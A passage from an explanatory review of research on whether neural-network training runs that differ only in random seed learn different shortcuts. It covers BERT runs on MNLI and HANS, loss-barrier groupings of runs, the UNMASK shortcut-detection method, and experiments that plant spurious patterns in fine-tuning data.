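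Watson and colleagues contrast the 33% with 94% for a support vector machine (SVM), an older, kernel-based type of classifier. But the SVM classified handwritten digits rather than X-rays, and neural networks scored between 0% and 22% on the same digits. The SVM's high score is unsurprising because its training problem has a single best solution, so retraining should return nearly the same model.

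The study did not vary label noise. A program extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, so some are probably wrong, but the researchers had no corrected labels for comparison. The results on digits suggest that wrong labels are not the main cause of low consistency. One type of network classified 99.4% of the digits correctly but had a consistency of zero.

Two networks can also have low consistency without relying on different features, because the measure depends on whether a difference in their importance scores is detectable, not on whether it is large enough to matter. Suppose their scores match on every pixel except one in the corner, which always gets 0.001 from one network and 0 from the other. The simple classifier could tell the networks apart every time, so their consistency would be zero.

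In the X-rays, the explanations differed in the background as well as in the lungs and heart. Watson and colleagues suggest that the background differences come from spurious correlations that vary between networks. They did not test whether altering the backgrounds changed the predictions, or compare which images the networks got wrong. Chong and colleagues cite the study for the claim that spurious correlations cause structured errors, but without those tests it supports the claim only weakly.

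### A hundred runs and one known shortcut

Experimenters can test for a shortcut more directly with examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the sentence-pair dataset MNLI. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which comes from the same source as the training data.

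The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This shortcut has some basis in MNLI. In a sample with equal numbers of each label, Ravuru and Srivastava found that 54% of pairs with more than half their words in common were entailments.

Every run scored between 93% and 98% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, but accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs where it gives the wrong answer. The table breaks down the second group by sentence structure. None of the hypotheses in this group follows from its premise, and guessing would score 50%.

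| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
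| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

These errors are structured, and in the first four rows they also depend on the run. For pairs like those in the first row, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 17 percentage points. On 1,000 pairs, it would be only about 1.2 points if each run had independently misjudged each pair with the same probability, and about 39 points if each run had either always or never used the word-overlap shortcut. The runs therefore seem to differ in how strongly they rely on word overlap.

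In the last row, nearly every run made the same mistake. HANS also tests two other shortcuts. On examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, every run had low accuracy, at 1–14% for one shortcut and 3–24% for the other. So the runs shared some shortcuts, and the same shortcut can cause shared errors in one kind of sentence and errors that vary between runs in another.

The average run was right on only 19% of the pairs with subject and object swapped, so even a majority vote of all 100 runs would be right on fewer than 40% of them.

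Large differences on HANS can also add little to disagreement on ordinary data. If 1% of ordinary test pairs resembled those in the table, and two runs disagreed on half of them, overall disagreement would rise by only half a percentage point. McCoy and colleagues found that pairs of runs disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI development set. Their results fit link 4, that average accuracy hardly changes, but don't show that shortcuts caused most of the disagreement on ordinary examples.

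McCoy and colleagues added no label noise, but MNLI already contains some doubtful labels. All 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 development examples wrong, and the researchers consider some of the labels on those examples arguably incorrect. In one such example, the premise gives the share of a company's hospital beds that are empty. The hypothesis attributes that figure to a report that the premise doesn't mention, but the label is "entailment".

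In an earlier experiment, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in artificial sequences. All 50 scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but their scores on one harder test ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. Such artificial data need not contain any wrong labels, so this is stronger evidence that label noise isn't necessary for runs to differ.

### Two groups of runs

HANS accuracy depends only on which label a model predicts, so it could also vary widely between runs if the models give two labels nearly equal scores. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared the weights of the same 100 BERT runs and provides some evidence against that explanation.

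They mixed the weights of two runs, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in different proportions and measured the loss $L$ of each mixture on ordinary MNLI data. With a share $\alpha$ of the first run's weights, the height of the barrier between the runs is the largest value of

$$L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \left[\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right]$$

A high barrier means some mixture of the two runs performs much worse than the runs themselves. Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two runs as the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and used these distances to sort the runs into two groups.

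| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 88 | 12 |
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group treated sentences largely as unordered collections of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but this made it more prone to a different shortcut, assuming that a premise entails any complete clause within it. A run using this shortcut would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Runs that did well on such sentences tended to be in the smaller group.

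The group of runs that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, which is the best evidence here that runs can learn different shortcuts. If the runs differed only in how readily they answered "entailment", those that gave that answer less readily would do better on both tests.

However, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 29% of the total variance in accuracy where word overlap misleads, and the standard deviation within the larger group was still 11 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore seems to go too far in treating sorting the runs by these barriers as essentially equivalent to sorting them by HANS accuracy.

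Results on other tasks were less clear. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs, the groups differed by 1.2 points on questions with rearranged words and by 0.7 points on ordinary questions. Scores on the ordinary questions separated the groups more cleanly, so one group may simply have been better overall. On a grammar dataset, only one of 48 runs was distinct from the rest.

### Shortcuts that runs share

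The split into groups may be specific to BERT. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among RoBERTa runs, which also did much better on examples where word overlap is misleading. The groups also largely disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained only the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model. Juneja and colleagues point out that averaging such similar models may help little.

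RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, suggests that longer pre-training makes one set of features stand out as the most useful for a task, so that every fine-tuning run adopts it. It also predicts that the largest language models will behave more like BERT, because developers usually stop pre-training them well before further training stops helping. This is a conjecture from a few model families, and RoBERTa's pre-training also differed from BERT's in other ways. If the conjecture is right, how much the features vary between seeds depends on the pre-trained model. Chong and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3, so the results for BERT may not apply to their ensembles.

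Even separately developed models can share a shortcut. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on 368 new sentence pairs that none could have seen in training. Some pairs imitated MNLI, including its use of words that hint at the label, and others avoided the best-known cues. When they removed all nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs. When they instead removed function words, which include negations such as "not", the advantage reversed.

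These models answered from a prompt rather than being fine-tuned repeatedly on one dataset, so the experiment does not test link 3. It does show that models with different starting weights can rely on the same cue. If wrong labels strengthened a cue that models already tend to use, runs might become more alike.

### Testing shortcuts one by one

HANS covers three shortcuts that researchers already knew about. Wrong labels might create others that nobody has thought of. UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava applied to MNLI and film reviews, searches for candidates automatically:

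1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of code that can check any text for it.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second test checks that the association also holds in other examples.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
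4. A language model edits the pattern out of texts, and another model checks the edits.

A classifier relies on the pattern if the edits significantly reduce the probability it gives to the associated label, by more than three percentage points. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns in BERT and RoBERTa, with three seeds for each model. Within each model, every pattern was a shortcut either in all three runs or in none. The two models differed on three patterns. The choice of pre-trained model therefore mattered more than the seed, which is evidence against link 3 for these patterns and models.

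Agreement among three seeds is not strong evidence that separate runs rely on the same features, because three seeds can easily miss an unusual run. If 12% of runs behave differently, as in Juneja and colleagues' smaller group, there is a 68% chance that three runs include none of them. A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences in degree. Removing one form of word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by an average of 15.0 points, with a standard deviation across seeds of 3.2 points. By this test, most of McCoy and colleagues' runs would probably count as relying on word overlap, despite their very different scores on HANS.

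Whether a pattern passes the test may also depend on how many examples contain it. The only pattern that neither model appeared to use combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. But removing it caused an average drop of 7.4 points, similar to the drop for some patterns that passed. This pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

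Experimenters could add UNMASK to a comparison of clean and noisy runs. They would search both versions of the dataset for patterns, then apply the same edits to every run. If noisy labels increase reliance on shortcuts (link 1), the average drop should be larger in the noisy group. If link 3 holds, the drops should also vary more between noisy runs than between clean runs. Experimenters could compare HANS scores in the same way.

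Both comparisons need many runs. If the drops follow a normal distribution, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 35% of the standard deviation with five runs and 10% with 50.

UNMASK would probably miss accidental cues from rare words. It keeps only patterns that occur often enough for a statistical test, and a word that appears in five mislabelled reviews would rarely qualify. Experimenters could test such words by choosing them from the noisy dataset and adding them to new reviews.

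### When two features compete

Another approach is to make two features equally good predictors in training and then test which one the model follows when they conflict. In experiments published in 2026, a classifier learned to separate computer code in Spanish from prose in English, which it could do by language or by type of text. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified by language.

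The experiments covered 663 pairs made from 37 features, mostly with the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. Each feature received a "strength" $s$, similar to a chess rating. For features $A$ and $B$, the difference in strength predicts how strongly the classifier favours $A$ when they conflict:

$$\text{margin} \approx s_A - s_B$$

The margin is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. After fine-tuning, this formula predicted the winning feature 92% of the time for pairs not used to estimate the strengths.

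The seed mattered most when two features were about equally strong. In those cases, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed, as link 3 requires. But in about 40% of these runs, the model gave almost every text the same label and used neither feature.

Random label errors would not favour either feature in this design. A wrong label on Spanish code contradicts both the language and the type of text. Noise can favour one feature only if the training data also contain exceptions, such as English code. Adding correctly labelled exceptions made the models rely more on the weaker feature, and the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the data. Mislabelling exceptions should therefore have the opposite effect.

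This suggests an experiment with film reviews. In the training set, most positive reviews would praise the soundtrack and most negative ones would criticise it, but a few of each kind would do the opposite. The experimenter would mislabel different numbers of these exceptions, train many runs at each noise level, and measure each run's margin on new reviews where the overall verdict conflicts with the opinion of the soundtrack. A shift in the average margin towards the soundtrack would support link 1, and a wider spread between runs would support link 3. Because the margin uses probabilities, near-ties would not distort the result.

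### Shortcuts planted in training data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, only the good answers contained a date, although dates had nothing to do with correctness.

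The experiment compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers. DPO and KTO also use bad answers. DPO pairs each bad answer with a good one, while KTO labels each answer individually as good or bad. The table gives average accuracy across the three models, first with the pattern in 10% of examples and then in 90%.

| Planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
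|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to maths problems always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Good answers about a text contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Preferred response to questions about a text is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on maths problems rose by more than ten points as the pattern became more common, but accuracy on questions about a text collapsed when "no answer" became the usual response. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of pattern.

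These results are about spurious patterns in general, not label noise. Most of the planted patterns leave the good answers correct, and the study has no condition without planted patterns. It also tested only one model per setting, so it cannot show whether different seeds would lead to different shortcuts. One could check whether a model used the date shortcut by adding irrelevant dates to wrong answers and measuring whether the model became more likely to prefer them.

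One advantage of planting patterns to test the 2022 hypothesis is that the experimenter knows exactly which shortcuts are available. To separate the effect of wrong labels from that of the patterns themselves, the experimenter could plant several equally common patterns and leave them unchanged while swapping the good and bad answers in some training pairs. In some conditions the swaps would be random, and in others they would make one pattern a better predictor of the recorded preference. Training with many seeds per condition would show whether the swaps led different runs to rely on different patterns or all of them to rely on the same one.
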